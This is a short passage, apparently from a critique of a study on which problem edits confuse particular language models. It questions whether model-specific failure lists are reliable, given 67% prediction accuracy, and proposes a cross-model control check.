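The claims about differences between models are less secure. Adding an irrelevant variable is listed as a good way to confuse GPT-5 but not the other models. Swapping one arithmetic operator for another is listed as a good strategy against Gemini 2.5 Pro and a bad one against GPT-5 and o4-mini. However, predictions based on the Gemini 2.5 Pro list were only 67% correct, so any single item on it could be wrong. A simple check would be to have the reader model use GPT-5's list to predict o4-mini's mistakes. If the predictions were just as accurate, the list would contain little that was specific to GPT-5.
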